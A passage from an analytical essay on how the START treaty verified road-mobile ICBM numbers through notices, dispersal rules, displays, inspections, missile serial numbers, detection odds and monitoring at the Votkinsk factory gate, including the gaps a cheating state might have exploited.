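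The final message also updated the accounts to 34 launchers at Base A and 29 at Base B, with the total unchanged at 63. The owner did not need to send a separate notice of the change in data, because the five-day rule did not apply where another notice already covered the change. The new figures would appear again in the next six-monthly full exchange of data.

### Checking accounts instead of following launchers

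For the ten days of the relocation, the other side knows that two launchers are at A, at B or somewhere between them. If the owner used all 25 days and then the full 48 hours to report, this uncertainty would last 27 days. The position reports do not shorten it, because the owner had to record a position at least every four days while the launchers were outside the deployment area but sent these records only after arrival. In the example, the position from 18 June reaches the other side more than three days late, when the launchers are already at a base it knows about, so an attacker could not use that position.

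Positions reported late are still useful for checking photographs. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, as copied by the Federation of American Scientists, the notices were meant to help each side understand activities that its satellites and other sensors detected, and to help it prepare for inspections. An analyst with a 15 June picture of a missile truck on a highway could wait for the final notice and see whether the relocation explained it.

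The comparison is rough. Suppose the positions recorded on 14 and 18 June are 1,000 km apart and the crews drive at most 320 km a day, or 1,280 km over the four days. The photograph can show one of these two launchers only if the distance from the first position to the photographed spot and on to the second position is no more than 1,280 km. This allows for a detour of up to about 400 km to either side of the direct line. A truck 600 km off the line would need another explanation. If the crews could drive day and night, they could detour much farther and the check would be much weaker.

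The owner also had to write its report without knowing which photographs the other side held. It could estimate when satellites had passed overhead, but a photograph might still contradict any false position it reported.

START let each side check the number of launchers much as auditors check a bank's books, by comparing an opening balance, a list of transactions and a closing balance without watching the money move. Neither side received the fresh positions that would have helped it attack the other's launchers. Advance notice of a relocation did let the other side point its satellites at the origin, the destination and the main roads between them. But the treaty limited relocations, so at most a small part of a large force was exposed in this way at any one time.

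### What a cheater could do between notices

The lack of notices for routine movements would have most helped a country hiding a surplus launcher in the forest. If Base A had a secret 37th launcher and it was photographed in the deployment area, it would have looked like one of the other 36 on a training trip.

The recall could expose a launcher hidden in the forest. Once the 24 hours allowed for return were up, every launcher at the base should have been in a restricted area or at the maintenance facility, apart from the few that the owner could account for. Launchers in restricted areas that the inspectors had not chosen to visit had to stay there until six hours after the introductory briefing. If a satellite photographed a launcher in the forest during that time, the owner could no longer explain it as routine training. The crew could best avoid detection by staying under camouflage nets,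 so the check depended on a satellite passing at the right time and seeing through them.

A relocation could have provided cover for a surplus launcher on the open road. The owner might announce two launchers and send three, hoping that no satellite would photograph them together. If the third went to Base B, it would raise the number of launchers there from the declared 29 to 30, and its missile would have a serial number that the owner had not reported as arriving. Inspectors who visited the right restricted area could find both discrepancies. The owner could avoid this by hiding the launcher somewhere else, but would need a new explanation for any later sighting outside a deployment area.

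Transits left a different gap, because a spare missile could lawfully be away from its depot for up to 30 days and START set no minimum stay at the end of a trip. An owner could have sent the same missile from one depot to another, kept it there for a day and sent it out again, so that it spent nearly all its time on the road. The transit rules did not keep it off roads near a base, so repeated transits would have weakened the distance rules meant to slow reloading. But each arrival required a notice with the missile's serial number, so the other side would soon have noticed the same missile moving back and forth.

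If the owner never reported a trip, the missile would still be listed at its old depot. Inspectors who expected 20 missiles there would find 19 and could work out from the serial numbers which one was missing. Empty launchers were harder to trace because the transit notice gave only how many there were and their type. An owner could have swapped one for another of the same type without creating a discrepancy in the notices.

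Inspections determined how long a discrepancy could last. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* describes a combined yearly quota for each side of 15 data-update inspections and visits to look for secret missile assembly, with at most two a year at any one site. An owner whose depot had already had two visits knew that no more of these inspections could take place there until the following year. It could have moved a missile out in the meantime and brought it back before the next visit, and only a satellite or an informant would have been likely to reveal the trip. Comparing notices also could not reveal a missile that had never been declared, because its owner would have no initial entry to account for and no movement to report.

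## Exercise dispersals and operational dispersals

START had separate rules for dispersals, in which launchers left their bases together. An exercise dispersal was practice for a crisis, and the treaty limited how often one could take place and how long it could last. An operational dispersal was for real military reasons, such as responding to a crisis, and had no such limits. While it lasted, a country could stop sending most notices and refuse all inspections. Articles XIII and XIV of the treaty text published by the U.S. State Department contain the rules, and the department's *Protocol on Notifications* gives the deadlines for notices.

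### Practising for a crisis

The owner had to announce an exercise dispersal no later than 18 hours after it began, so its launchers could be in the forest for most of a day before the other side was notified. The notice gave the bases involved and the starting time, but not the number of launchers that had left or their destinations. Woolf's chapter in the Podvig volume describes notices before and after an exercise, but the protocol did not require advance notice for mobile missiles. It did require 48 hours' advance notice of a major exercise with heavy bombers, which may explain the discrepancy. Advance notice of a missile exercise would have let the other side watch the launchers leave by satellite and learn how crews would scatter in a crisis.

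Launchers on an exercise had to stay inside their deployment area, where START already let any number of them make routine movements without notice. Declaring an exercise let the owner avoid interruptions. After the owner sent the notice, the other side could not name the bases involved for a check of launcher or warhead numbers, or request a display there, until the exercise ended. Crews on routine movements, by contrast, were subject to the 24-hour recall for data-update inspections.

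Because an exercise blocked inspections, START limited each exercise to 30 days and allowed no more than two in any period of two calendar years. An owner that held none in 1995 could have held two nearly back-to-back in November and December 1996, covering up to 60 days. It would then have had to wait until January 1998 to hold another. In the long run, exercises could block inspections at a base up to about 8 percent of the time.

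An exercise also could not go ahead from a base that inspectors had already named until they had finished inspecting it. This made it risky for an owner to wait the full 18 hours before sending its notice. For example, if an exercise began at 06:00, the notice was due by midnight. If inspectors named the base at 18:00 and the owner had not yet sent the notice, the inspection took priority and the exercise at that base had to stop.

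The closing notice was due within eight hours of the end of the exercise and had to account for every launcher that had not returned. For example, Base A might have 36 launchers when an exercise begins. Two are already relocating to Base B and stay under the relocation rules. Four are out on training trips and automatically become part of the exercise. Of the 30 at home, 24 leave and six stay behind. A month later, 27 of the 28 launchers in the exercise are back and one is in the forest with a broken axle. The owner must report which restricted area it is missing from, and either give its location and the reason it is there or take inspectors to it.

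Woolf explains that exercises worried the negotiators because hidden, undeclared missiles might join the force among the returning launchers. In the example, Base A now has 34 declared launchers, including the one in the forest. If the owner did not have to report the one in the forest, a secret launcher could take its place in the garage, and inspectors would still count 34. START therefore let inspectors visit after an exercise to check that the launchers at the base and those still away did not together exceed the declared number.

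### Dispersing for real

Article XIV set no limit on how many operational dispersals a country could hold, how long they could last or how many launchers could take part. Launchers could also leave their deployment areas. The article covered missile submarines and heavy bombers too, so it was useful to the United States, which had no mobile ICBMs in service.

A country that began an operational dispersal had to announce it within 18 hours and give its reasons. Article XIV did not list acceptable reasons or let the other side reject the ones given, and the State Department's annex of definitions has no entry for "operational dispersal". A vague reference to international tension might therefore have been enough.

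| Rule | Exercise dispersal | Operational dispersal |
|---|---|---|
| Opening notice | Within 18 hours after the start | Within 18 hours after the start |
| Contents of the opening notice | Bases involved, date and time | Date, time and reasons |
| Number allowed | Two in any two calendar years | No limit |
| Maximum length | 30 days | No limit |
| Where road-mobile launchers may go | Inside the deployment area | Outside it as well |
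| Other notices | Continue | The country may suspend nearly all of them |
| Inspections and displays | Most stop at the bases involved | The country may suspend all of them |
| Closing notice | Within eight hours after the end | No deadline |
| Where road-mobile launchers must be at the end | In their restricted areas, unless the owner accounts for them | In their deployment areas or relocating |

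When an operational dispersal began, all of the country's strategic weapons counted as part of it, including missiles in silos. The country could then suspend notices, inspections, displays and its own work on converting or destroying weapons. To do so, it had to send a separate notice listing which notices, inspections and displays it was suspending and from what date. It could resume them before the dispersal ended. It could also suspend an inspection that was already under way, and the unfinished inspection then did not count towards the other side's annual quota.

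Article XIV gave these rights to "each Party", so if one side declared a dispersal, the other could also suspend its notices and refuse inspections on its territory. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Inspection Protocol* supports this reading, since it has a rule for a country that suspends inspections because of the other side's dispersal. A government that declared a dispersal therefore risked losing its opponent's notices and the right to inspect its opponent's territory during a crisis.

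START's numerical limits and its ban on interfering with satellites still applied. A country also had to keep announcing its missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, according to the US government analysis copied by FAS. An unannounced test launch during a crisis could have looked like the start of an attack.

During a dispersal, a country could not suspend portal monitoring, the permanent presence of foreign inspectors at a factory's exits, so the monitors could keep counting new mobile missiles as they left the factory. But the two governments then had to agree through diplomatic channels on each special flight bringing in monitors or supplies. A government could have blocked replacement monitors while leaving the existing team in place.

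A country that used its right to stop destroying weapons during a dispersal might also have exceeded a START limit if a deadline passed before it resumed. The treaty required reductions in three phases, ending three, five and seven years after it entered into force. Article XIV did not postpone these deadlines, and a country could take credit only for weapons it had eliminated before the dispersal.

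### Restoring the accounts

An operational dispersal ended at the date and time given in the closing notice, but the protocol set no deadline for sending that notice. The dispersing country had to resume notifications within three days of sending it, and the other side regained its right to inspections and displays after four days.

If a dispersal began on 1 March and the country sent its closing notice at noon on 30 May, notices would resume by noon on 2 June and inspection rights would return at noon on 3 June. Once inspectors named a base, its crews would have up to 24 hours to return their launchers there. Inspectors might therefore not get a full count at any base until 4 June, 95 days after the dispersal began.

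The country also had to report on the period it had missed, in one of two ways. It could send every notice it had withheld, including those for completed relocations, with their dates, serial numbers and recorded positions. Or it could send a complete set of updated treaty data and notices of any movements still under way, but then it also had to send withheld notices on some other subjects, such as flight tests and new types of missile.

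The updated data would have been less useful for checking photographs. If a satellite had photographed a launcher on a highway in April, a late relocation notice could have confirmed or contradicted an innocent explanation. New totals in June would show where the owner now placed its launchers, but not which one had been on the highway.

START also required less information about individual launchers after an operational dispersal than after an exercise. The closing notice did not have to list launchers missing from their restricted areas, because they could lawfully remain elsewhere in their deployment areas. The special post-dispersal inspections applied only to exercises. After an operational dispersal, the other side could instead make up to two requests for displays at missile or bomber bases within 30 days, without using its annual quota. Each request could cover at most 10 percent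 of the deployed road-mobile launchers, so two requests would have covered at most 48 of the 243 launchers in the Kataev paper. Ordinary inspections would have had to cover the rest.

There appears to be no public record of either side declaring an operational dispersal. Semenov (2021), in *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations*, writes that START had about 150 kinds of notice and that only about 30 were used. That is consistent with Article XIV never having been invoked but doesn't prove it, because Semenov does not list which ones were used. As far as is publicly known, nobody has tested how well the accounts could recover after a long suspension.

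### The case for a crisis exception

It is hard to imagine either government signing the treaty without the exception in Article XIV. Soviet planners expected every mobile regiment to leave its base in a crisis. Without the exception, launchers could have left their garages only for the deployment area, and inspectors could have had them recalled. An enemy preparing an attack could have named a base for inspection, and within a day the launchers based there would have been back in their small restricted areas.

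The need to protect launchers in a crisis is a good reason to suspend the recall rule and most movement notices, but Article XIV also let a country close its silo bases and spare-missile depots to inspectors, although silos cannot disperse and many of the spares would not have been on launchers. A government preparing for war might have refused to admit foreign inspectors anywhere, whatever the treaty required. Even so, protecting launchers in a crisis does not explain why the suspension could continue indefinitely.

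If the treaty had no exception and a frightened government dispersed its launchers anyway, the other side would see both preparations for war and a treaty violation. The treaty might not survive, even if the crisis passed. A lawful suspension gave both sides a procedure for announcing a dispersal, explaining it and later returning to normal.

But a government that was not in a crisis could use the same procedure just to keep inspectors out. To withdraw from START, a country had to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. It could start an operational dispersal at once and explain itself up to 18 hours later. A dispersal was therefore a much quicker way to end inspections, and the country could still claim to be in the treaty.

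One side's breach does not always end the other side's compliance with a treaty's limits. Russia suspended New START in 2023, which NIPP (2026), the journal of an American think tank critical of the treaty, calls illegal. According to the same article, the United States still kept to the numerical limits until the treaty expired in February 2026. The comparison is loose, since Russia was not dispersing its missiles in a sudden crisis, but it suggests that a government may have its own reasons to keep to the limits after the other side stops cooperating.

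The exception also depended on the two sides being able to restore the count afterwards. Inspectors could test the declared figures once they were restored under Article XIV, but they could not recover what they would have seen during the suspension. A country that used the suspension to move missiles from a secret factory to a hidden depot could have left them out of its final report. Factory monitors would have counted only missiles leaving the declared plant. Inspectors might have missed the hidden missiles in normal times too, but a long suspension would have removed many chances to notice a discrepancy.

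Article XIV also set no minimum number of launchers for a dispersal, so the cost of keeping launchers in the field would not necessarily have limited how long a dispersal lasted. As the article was worded, a country could apparently have kept one launcher in the field, brought the rest home and continued to refuse inspections. The other side could have complained to the treaty's compliance commission, suspended its own cooperation or withdrawn from the treaty, but it could not have forced the dispersal to end.

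The case for letting launchers leave their bases without limit is much stronger than the case for an unlimited suspension of inspections. The negotiators could have required a new statement of reasons every 30 days, or let inspectors return to depots after a fixed period, without forcing any launcher back to its base during a crisis. Neither change would have stopped a determined cheater, but either would have made it harder to present an indefinite suspension as a response to an emergency.

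### Leaving before inspectors arrived

Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator for New START, described a dispute about smaller and faster departures in a 2021 memoir that Woolf quotes. She wrote that Russia could "flush the mobile missiles out of range of our inspectors" after the United States had announced an inspection. She recalled "many frustrated exchanges" about this in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where the START parties discussed such disputes.

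How much an owner could gain by moving launchers out before an inspection depended on the kind of inspection. Russia received 16 hours' warning before an American team landed, but did not learn which base the team would visit until the inspectors named it. Woolf writes that under START, launchers could still leave for one hour after that. In a data-update inspection, the recall would have brought back nearly all the launchers that left, but it did not apply to inspections of the number of warheads on a missile. If six of the ten launchers in a restricted area left within the hour, inspectors might have only four missiles to choose from. An owner with extra warheads on some of its missiles could have sent those missiles out.

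START did not let the owner start an exercise dispersal from a base once inspectors had named it. The owner could have used the earlier 16-hour warning to declare an exercise at its most sensitive bases, but only within the limit of two exercises in two years. A departure in the final hour would more likely have passed as a routine movement. The treaty did not permit routine movements for the purpose of avoiding inspectors, but the other side would have had trouble proving why the crew had left.

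Woolf concludes that leaving within the hour was not technically a violation. She adds that the departures were visible, and that if they persisted and the commission could not resolve them, they would affect how the other side judged the country's commitment to the treaty. This seems right, though such departures could be hard to see in practice. Her reading also means that an owner could make inspections much less useful without breaking a specific rule.

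It is less clear how often Russia did this under START. U.S. Mission Geneva's *START Follow-on Negotiations, Geneva (SFO-GVA-VI)* (2009), a leaked cable from the New START talks, states that the United States had not detected any rapid departures of mobile missiles in response to START inspections. It attributes the practice to the later years of INF Treaty inspections and says START's 24-hour recall was intended partly to discourage it. The cable lists Gottemoeller as the official who classified it.

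The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Gottemoeller may have been remembering arguments about what Russia could do, or mixing up the two treaties, but the commission she named dealt with START. The history the cable gives is also doubtful. INF inspections continued for about a decade after the two sides signed START in 1991, so departures late in the inspection period could not have prompted a rule that already existed. The cable is still the better evidence of what the United States had detected, because the delegation wrote it for officials in Washington while START was in force.

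Even so, failing to detect departures does not prove that there were none. Some members of the delegation pointed out in the same cable that launchers stood in closed garages, so satellites could not show how many were at a base on a given day or how many left shortly before an inspection.

Gottemoeller had given a more reassuring account in July 2010. The Moscow Times (2010) reported that she said the two sides had resolved their most significant disputes, including one over the movement of launchers for the SS-27, a newer Russian missile. She also said neither side had ever accused the other of violating START. That seems to conflict with the 2005 American finding that Russia had violated Article VI by keeping launchers outside their restricted areas. The SS-27 dispute may have concerned the undeclared "break-in" area for new launchers rather than departures before inspections.

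The 2009 cable also shows that American officials disagreed about whether the recall was worth keeping in the new treaty. Some thought it added little, because a secret force would not return when inspectors named a base, and Russia could copy serial numbers onto undeclared missiles. Others replied that without the recall, inspectors would find fewer launchers at the base and could check fewer serial numbers. The Russians objected that submarines and bombers did not have to return for inspections. They also suspected that the recall was meant to help American intelligence test how well its satellites could find launchers in the field.

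As a compromise, the delegation proposed that only launchers that had left the base in the 16 hours before inspectors named it would have to return. Launchers already in the field could stay hidden. But Russia would get 16 hours' warning before the inspectors landed, and they would name the base after that. If they named it four hours after landing, Russia would have had 20 hours' warning, and any launcher that left in the first four of those hours could have stayed out.

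## Checking the count with displays, inspections, serial numbers and factory monitors

Every figure and notice under START came from the side that owned the launchers. The other side could check them by asking the owner to bring launchers into the open for satellites to see, sending inspectors to a base at short notice, reading a serial number on each missile, and stationing its own people at the gate of the factory that assembled the missiles. Displays and inspections covered only places on agreed lists, but serial numbers and factory monitors also made it harder to supply a force hidden elsewhere.

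### Displays for satellites

Article XII of the treaty text published by the U.S. State Department gave each side seven display requests a year for road-mobile launchers, missile trains and heavy bombers combined. Each request could cover only one of these three types. No base for road-mobile launchers had to hold more than two displays a year.

Each request named one or more restricted areas at one base. The launchers based in those areas could make up no more than 10 percent of the owner's deployed road-mobile launchers, or 24 of the 243 in the Kataev paper. If each area had nine launchers, a request could cover two areas, or 18 launchers. A side that used all seven of its yearly requests this way, without repeating an area, would have covered about half the force but would have had no requests left for bombers.

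The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and last until 18 hours after it. If the request arrived at 22:00, the launchers had to be in view by 10:00 the next morning and could go back inside at 16:00. The requesting side chose when to send the request, so it could time those six hours to include a daylight satellite pass.

Crews had to park each launcher beside its shelter or halfway out of it, without nets, and keep the shelter roofs in the named areas open throughout. The roofs had to be open because a photograph of nine launchers beside nine closed shelters would not rule out a tenth launcher inside one of them.

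Displays were an easy way to confirm an honest owner's figures, but the 12 hours' warning gave a dishonest one time to prepare. Article XII applied to launchers "located within" the named areas. It did not require launchers in the field to return, or forbid launchers to leave before the display began. An owner with ten launchers in an area declared for nine could have sent one into the forest and displayed the rest.

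Once either side's inspectors had named a base to inspect, their government could not request a display there until they had left. Inspectors also could not name a base where a display was pending.

### How an inspection worked

Inspections gave the owner less chance to prepare. The data-update inspection was the main check on a base's figures. The US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* arranged the steps so that the owner learned as late as possible what the inspectors would look at. The table shows the steps of a visit to a base with 36 launchers in four restricted areas, with the inspectors moving as early as the rules allowed and the owner taking all the time it was permitted.

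| Time | What happens | What the owner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:00 | The inspecting side gives 16 hours' notice | Which airport the team will use |
| Tuesday 08:00 | The team lands | Nothing new |
| Tuesday 12:00 | The team names the base | Which base |
| Tuesday 13:00 | The freeze begins | Nothing new |
| Wednesday 12:00 | Deadline for launchers to return from the field and for the team to reach the base | Nothing new |
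| Wednesday 13:00 | The team finishes its briefing and names one restricted area | Which area |
| Wednesday 18:00 | Deadline for the team to reach an area less than 100 km from the maintenance facility | Nothing new |
| Thursday 13:00 | The inspection ends, unless the escorts agree to up to eight more hours | Nothing new |

The inspecting side chose the base and the restricted area, while the owner chose the route and provided the transport. The owner could narrow down the likely sites from the airport the inspectors used, because each airport served a fixed list of sites. But the owner had to bring its launchers home before it learned which area the team would visit, so it had to have all four areas in order.

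Under the freeze, the owner could bring launchers into the base but could not remove missiles, launchers or any container large enough to hold a missile. The later dispute about launchers leaving before inspections arose from the hour between the naming of the base and the start of the freeze.

A team had at most ten inspectors, who could split into groups of two or more, patrol the perimeter and stand at the exits of large buildings. The US State Department's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects* gave them the right to confirm the declared numbers and "the absence of any other item of inspection". Without the right to confirm absence, inspectors who counted nine launchers in nine garages would have had no grounds to look for a tenth in a workshop.

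Under START, an object's size determined whether inspectors could look inside it. For Soviet missiles, the standard was a cylinder based on the first stage of the SS-25. If any dimension of a crate, vehicle or shed was less than 97 percent of the standard, the object could not hold a missile and inspectors had no right to open it. Inspectors could not take photographs. If they and their escorts disagreed about an object, an escort took two instant pictures and each side kept one.

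A data-update inspection covered only one restricted area and the maintenance facility. In the example, the team would have checked the garages of nine launchers and missed a surplus launcher in any of the other three areas.

Two other kinds of inspection covered a whole base. The first was the baseline inspection, which each side could use to check the other's opening figures at the start of the treaty, from late February to late June 1995. Inspectors could visit every restricted area at a base, and up to ten teams could work at once. START banned exercise dispersals for the whole period.

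After an exercise, the other side could carry out post-dispersal inspections at up to 40 percent of the road-mobile bases that had taken part, or at one base if 40 percent came to less than one. If five bases took part, it could inspect two. Launchers at all five had to stay where they were from the moment the exercise ended until the inspectors named the two bases. The inspectors had to do this within 48 hours of the closing notice. If the owner gave coordinates for a launcher still in the field instead of taking inspectors to it, the inspectors could not read the missile's serial number, but the other side could check by satellite that a launcher was there.

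Inspectors had a separate quota of ten inspections a year to check warheads. At each one they picked a missile, and the owner had to show that it carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to its type. If they asked to look inside a launcher that the owner had called empty and found a missile, they could inspect that missile too, without it counting as another inspection.

All these inspections took place at declared sites. Even the "suspect-site inspections", which looked for secret missile assembly, applied only to factories on an agreed list. Inspectors had no right to go to an unlisted warehouse and ask to see inside.

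### A number on every missile

Inspectors learn little about the national total by finding nine missiles at a base declared to have nine. Suppose a country declares 243 missiles but has 250. To prove the total wrong by counting, the other side would have to see more than 243 missiles at the same time. Otherwise the country could reply that the inspectors had counted some missiles twice.

START gave each missile for a mobile launcher a unique identifier. The US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* describes this as a non-repeating production number that the owner applied with its own technology. Within 30 days of START's entry into force, each side had to send the other a list of these numbers and each missile's location. Later notices of transits, relocations and other changes kept the list current.

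With a list of serial numbers and bases, one missile can be enough to prove a violation, so inspectors do not need to count them all. If they find a number that is not on the list, or one listed at a different base, the owner has to explain the discrepancy. A ceiling with such a list therefore works somewhat like the INF Treaty's total ban, under which a single missile was proof of cheating.

The serial numbers also helped inspectors detect "hot bunking". If an owner rotated twelve launchers through a base that listed nine, inspectors would read twelve different numbers there over several visits.

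An owner could evade this check by putting the same serial number on two missiles. Inspectors would notice the duplicate if they found it at another base, where it would not match the list, or if they saw both missiles at the same base. But if one stood in the garage while the other stayed hidden, inspectors could not detect the fraud from a plain serial number.

Steve Fetter and Thomas Garwin proposed a stronger version in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (1989). Under their scheme, the two sides would issue one tag for each weapon a treaty allowed, and any weapon without a valid tag would be a violation. The owner must not be able to copy a tag or move it to another weapon, so a good tag has a feature that even its maker cannot reproduce.

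One design from that period, developed at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, used clear plastic that set on the object's surface with reflective mineral flakes at random angles inside it. Inspectors would photograph the glints under lights from several directions and compare the photographs with those from the next visit. Making a second patch with the same glints would be extremely difficult, and peeling off the original would damage the pattern.

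Inspectors have to stand next to a missile to read such a patch, so it can confirm only the missiles they can reach. A tag that transmitted its identity could save them the trip, but an enemy might use the signal to aim at the launcher, which is also Woolf's objection to tracking sensors. The patch avoids this risk because it emits nothing. An owner might also worry about what else a foreign government had put into a tag, which may be one reason the START parties settled for numbers that each side applied itself.

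START made copying serial numbers a little harder for newer missiles. Missiles that existed when the two sides signed START had a number only on their sealed canisters. Those that left the factory later had a second number on the first stage inside, and the owner had to report which two numbers belonged together. Inspectors usually could not see the inner number, because START did not let them open a canister with a missile in it. If the owner had put a new missile into an old canister, the mismatch might have gone unnoticed until crews took the missile out to destroy it.

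The identifiers applied only to missiles. START required no equivalent number on the trucks.

### The odds of finding a surplus launcher

Inspectors could visit only some of the restricted areas each year, so they needed some luck to find a surplus launcher. A standard formula for sampling gives the odds:

P = 1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

P is the probability of finding at least one extra launcher. N is the number of restricted areas, k is the number that contain an extra launcher, and n is the number that inspectors check. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so inspectors could visit C(N, n) different sets of areas, and C(N−k, n) of those sets contain no extra launchers. Dividing the second number by the first gives the probability of missing them all.

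If an owner with 36 restricted areas puts one extra launcher in each of four of them, inspectors who check seven areas at random have about a 60 percent chance of finding at least one extra. There are 8,347,680 possible sets of seven areas, and 3,365,856 of these, or about 40 percent, contain none of the four areas with an extra launcher.

This is easy to check without large numbers. Inspectors leave 29 of the 36 areas unvisited, so the chance that the first extra launcher is in one of these is 29/36. If it is, the chance for the second is 28/35, followed by 27/34 for the third and 26/33 for the fourth. Multiplying the four fractions gives a 0.403 chance that all four are in unvisited areas.

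| Areas with an extra launcher | Chance of detection with 7 checks | Chance of detection with 15 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 42% |
| 2 | 36% | 67% |
| 4 | 60% | 90% |
| 10 | 92% | more than 99% |

Fifteen checks would have used a side's whole yearly quota of data-update inspections, leaving none for silo bases, submarine bases or missile depots. Seven checks a year is more realistic.

A 60 percent chance of detection is less worrying than it may sound, because four extra launchers would have added less than 2 percent to a force of 243. Podvig describes the usual standard for effective verification as detecting a significant violation in time to deny the violator its benefits. By that standard, the larger violations in the table matter most, and inspectors would also be most likely to find those. The chance of detection also grows over time. If the four launchers stayed in place for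 three years and inspectors drew seven new areas at random each year, the chance of missing all four in every year would be only about 7 percent.

The formula assumes that the owner cannot predict which area the inspectors will choose, that each extra launcher stays in its area until they arrive, and that they always recognise an extra launcher in the area they visit. Once the freeze had begun, it and the late choice of area made the first two assumptions fairly reasonable. The third depended on the declared figures and the right to search the whole area.

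START's quotas also meant that inspectors could not choose freely from all 36 areas, because each data-update inspection covered one area at one base. If there were nine bases with four areas each and inspectors visited seven different bases, an owner hiding four extra launchers would do better to spread them out. With one extra at each of four bases, the inspectors' chance of finding any would be about 58 percent, close to the formula's answer. With all four at one base, one in each area, it would rise to 78 percent, because inspecting any area at that base would reveal an extra launcher.

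It would do better still to keep the four launchers out of restricted areas altogether. If they were in a barn 50 km away, k would be zero, and the formula would give a zero chance of detection even if inspectors checked all 36 areas, because visits to declared sites cannot reveal what is at undeclared ones.

Inspections still made it harder to hide launchers, because hidden launchers could not safely use the garages and workshops of a normal base. But the odds of finding them depended on satellites, informants and the owner's mistakes, so no simple formula can give those odds. Podvig argues that in most compliance disputes, a government's unwillingness to cooperate is stronger evidence than anything inspectors find. That is less reassuring about a hidden force, because a government could cooperate fully at every declared base while keeping launchers elsewhere.

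### Monitors at the factory gate

Each treaty party could count the other's missiles as they left the factory, even though it could not search every possible hiding place. According to the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), American monitoring under START began in January 1995 at Votkinsk in Russia and Pavlograd in Ukraine. Pavlograd had assembled the rail-mobile SS-24, and monitoring there ended that May.

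The Votkinsk plant assembled the SS-25, and Americans had been monitoring its gates since 1988 under the INF Treaty. A US Department of Defense list of START agreements includes one on monitoring the plant under both treaties at once. The monitors stayed until START expired, and New START did not continue the practice, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted.

The owner had to fence the plant and send anything large enough to hold a missile through a single gate, called the portal, with no more than one rail line. The plant could also have two other road exits and four staff doors no wider than one metre. The owner had to block any tunnels under the perimeter and warn the monitors before an aircraft landed inside or a crane went up near the boundary. Up to 30 monitors worked at the plant and could tour the perimeter at any hour with an escort. The US State Department's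 *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment* lists television cameras for the portal.

According to the US State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, at least 30 minutes before anything large reached the gate, an escort told the monitors whether it contained a missile. If it did, the monitors looked at the canister, measured it, read its serial number and let it go without opening it. If the escort declared a canister empty, the owner had to prove it by opening an end, taking out the contents or letting the monitors scan it.

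It made sense to examine empty canisters more closely than full ones, because an owner had good reason to pass off a missile as an empty canister. It had little reason to do the reverse, since anything declared as a missile would count against its own limits.

For other large vehicles, the owner could choose whether the monitors measured, weighed or looked inside them. A truck that was too short or too light to carry a missile could leave unopened, so the plant could ship other products without revealing them. The two sides later agreed that when a railcar had to go out through the gate just to turn round, two monitors would stay with it and nobody could unload it until it came back.

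Watching one gate would have achieved little if crews could have assembled missiles elsewhere. START therefore also restricted first-stage motors, so that a secret assembly line would have needed a secret supply of them. The motors were allowed only at missile assembly plants and at listed sites that made, stored or tested them. A first-stage motor with its nozzle attached could leave an assembly plant only as part of a finished stage or missile.

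START had no monitors at the factories that built the launchers, and data-update inspections did not cover those factories either. The treaty does not explain why it watched missiles more closely than launchers, but there are good reasons to do so. A launcher needs a missile to attack, and can attack more than once if it has several. The SS-25 launcher can apparently be reloaded, according to the New Paradigms Forum's *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?*. The number of missiles therefore sets the upper limit on what a mobile force can fire. Large solid-fuel motors also need specialised plants, whereas heavy trucks have many other uses.

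With nobody at the factory gate to record when new launchers left, the other side had a less reliable count of them. When the United States objected to Russia's undeclared "break-in" area, it had no factory log to compare with the Russian figures.

### Adding up the missiles

The factory count let each side check the other's total for mobile missiles with simple arithmetic:

stock = opening stock + production − destruction − test firings

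Suppose an owner starts with 500 mobile missiles, including both deployed missiles and spares. Over the next year, the factory produces 30 more, crews destroy 20 and the owner fires four in tests, which should leave 506. If the owner reports only 500, six missiles are unaccounted for, and the serial numbers can show which six. The total also needs small corrections for accidents, which the owner had to report within five days, and for missiles in museums, where each side could place up to 20.

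The other side had a different way to check each part of the sum:

| Part of the sum | How the other side checked it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Baseline inspections and intelligence | Missiles hidden before the treaty began |
| Production | Monitors at the factory gate | A secret factory |
| Destruction | Inspectors on the spot | A substitute in the original missile's place |
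| Test firings | Launch notices, satellites and radar | A notice withheld or a launch missed |

START let an owner put silo missiles out of use by its own methods but required it to destroy mobile missiles by agreed procedures, which up to 20 foreign inspectors could watch. If crews burned a missile or blew it up, the owner had to lend the inspectors binoculars. A missile remained in the count until the procedure was complete. When one team of inspectors replaced another, crews had to finish the missile they were working on before the old team's leader left, and they could not start another until the new team had finished its briefing. This prevented the owner from swapping a half-destroyed missile for something else while nobody was watching.

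After a test firing, the owner also had to destroy the empty canister. Otherwise the owner could have put an undeclared missile into a canister with a genuine serial number.

The stock equation also helped enforce START's caps of 250 non-deployed missiles and 110 non-deployed launchers for mobile ICBMs. At most 125 of the missiles and 18 of the launchers could be for trains. If the owner in the example still has 267 deployed missiles, its spares rise from 233 to 239, and it can add 11 more before it reaches the cap. After that, each new missile that leaves Votkinsk must either replace one the owner has destroyed or fired, or go onto an additional deployed launcher and count against the main limits.

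The caps were still generous. The 250 permitted spare missiles were almost enough to give every one of the 267 mobile launchers in the Kataev paper a second missile. If the Soviet Union had left the treaty, it could also have loaded the 110 spare launchers with spare missiles and added them to the 243 road-mobile launchers in service, quickly expanding that force by 45 percent without any new production.

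Because the caps allowed so many spares, START tried to slow the use of these spares through its distance rules, its limits on transporter-loaders and its ban on rapid reload. Neither side could reload rapidly, or produce, test or deploy a system for doing so. Either side could still reload slowly during a war, when it might no longer follow the treaty.

The least certain figure in the count was the initial stock of missiles. If the Soviet Union had hidden 50 missiles before it submitted its first list, every later total would have been 50 too low, and even perfect monitoring at Votkinsk would not have revealed them. American intelligence could not confirm the Soviet figures for stored missiles in 1992. INF monitors had been at the Votkinsk gate since 1988, so the doubt was mainly about SS-25s produced before then.

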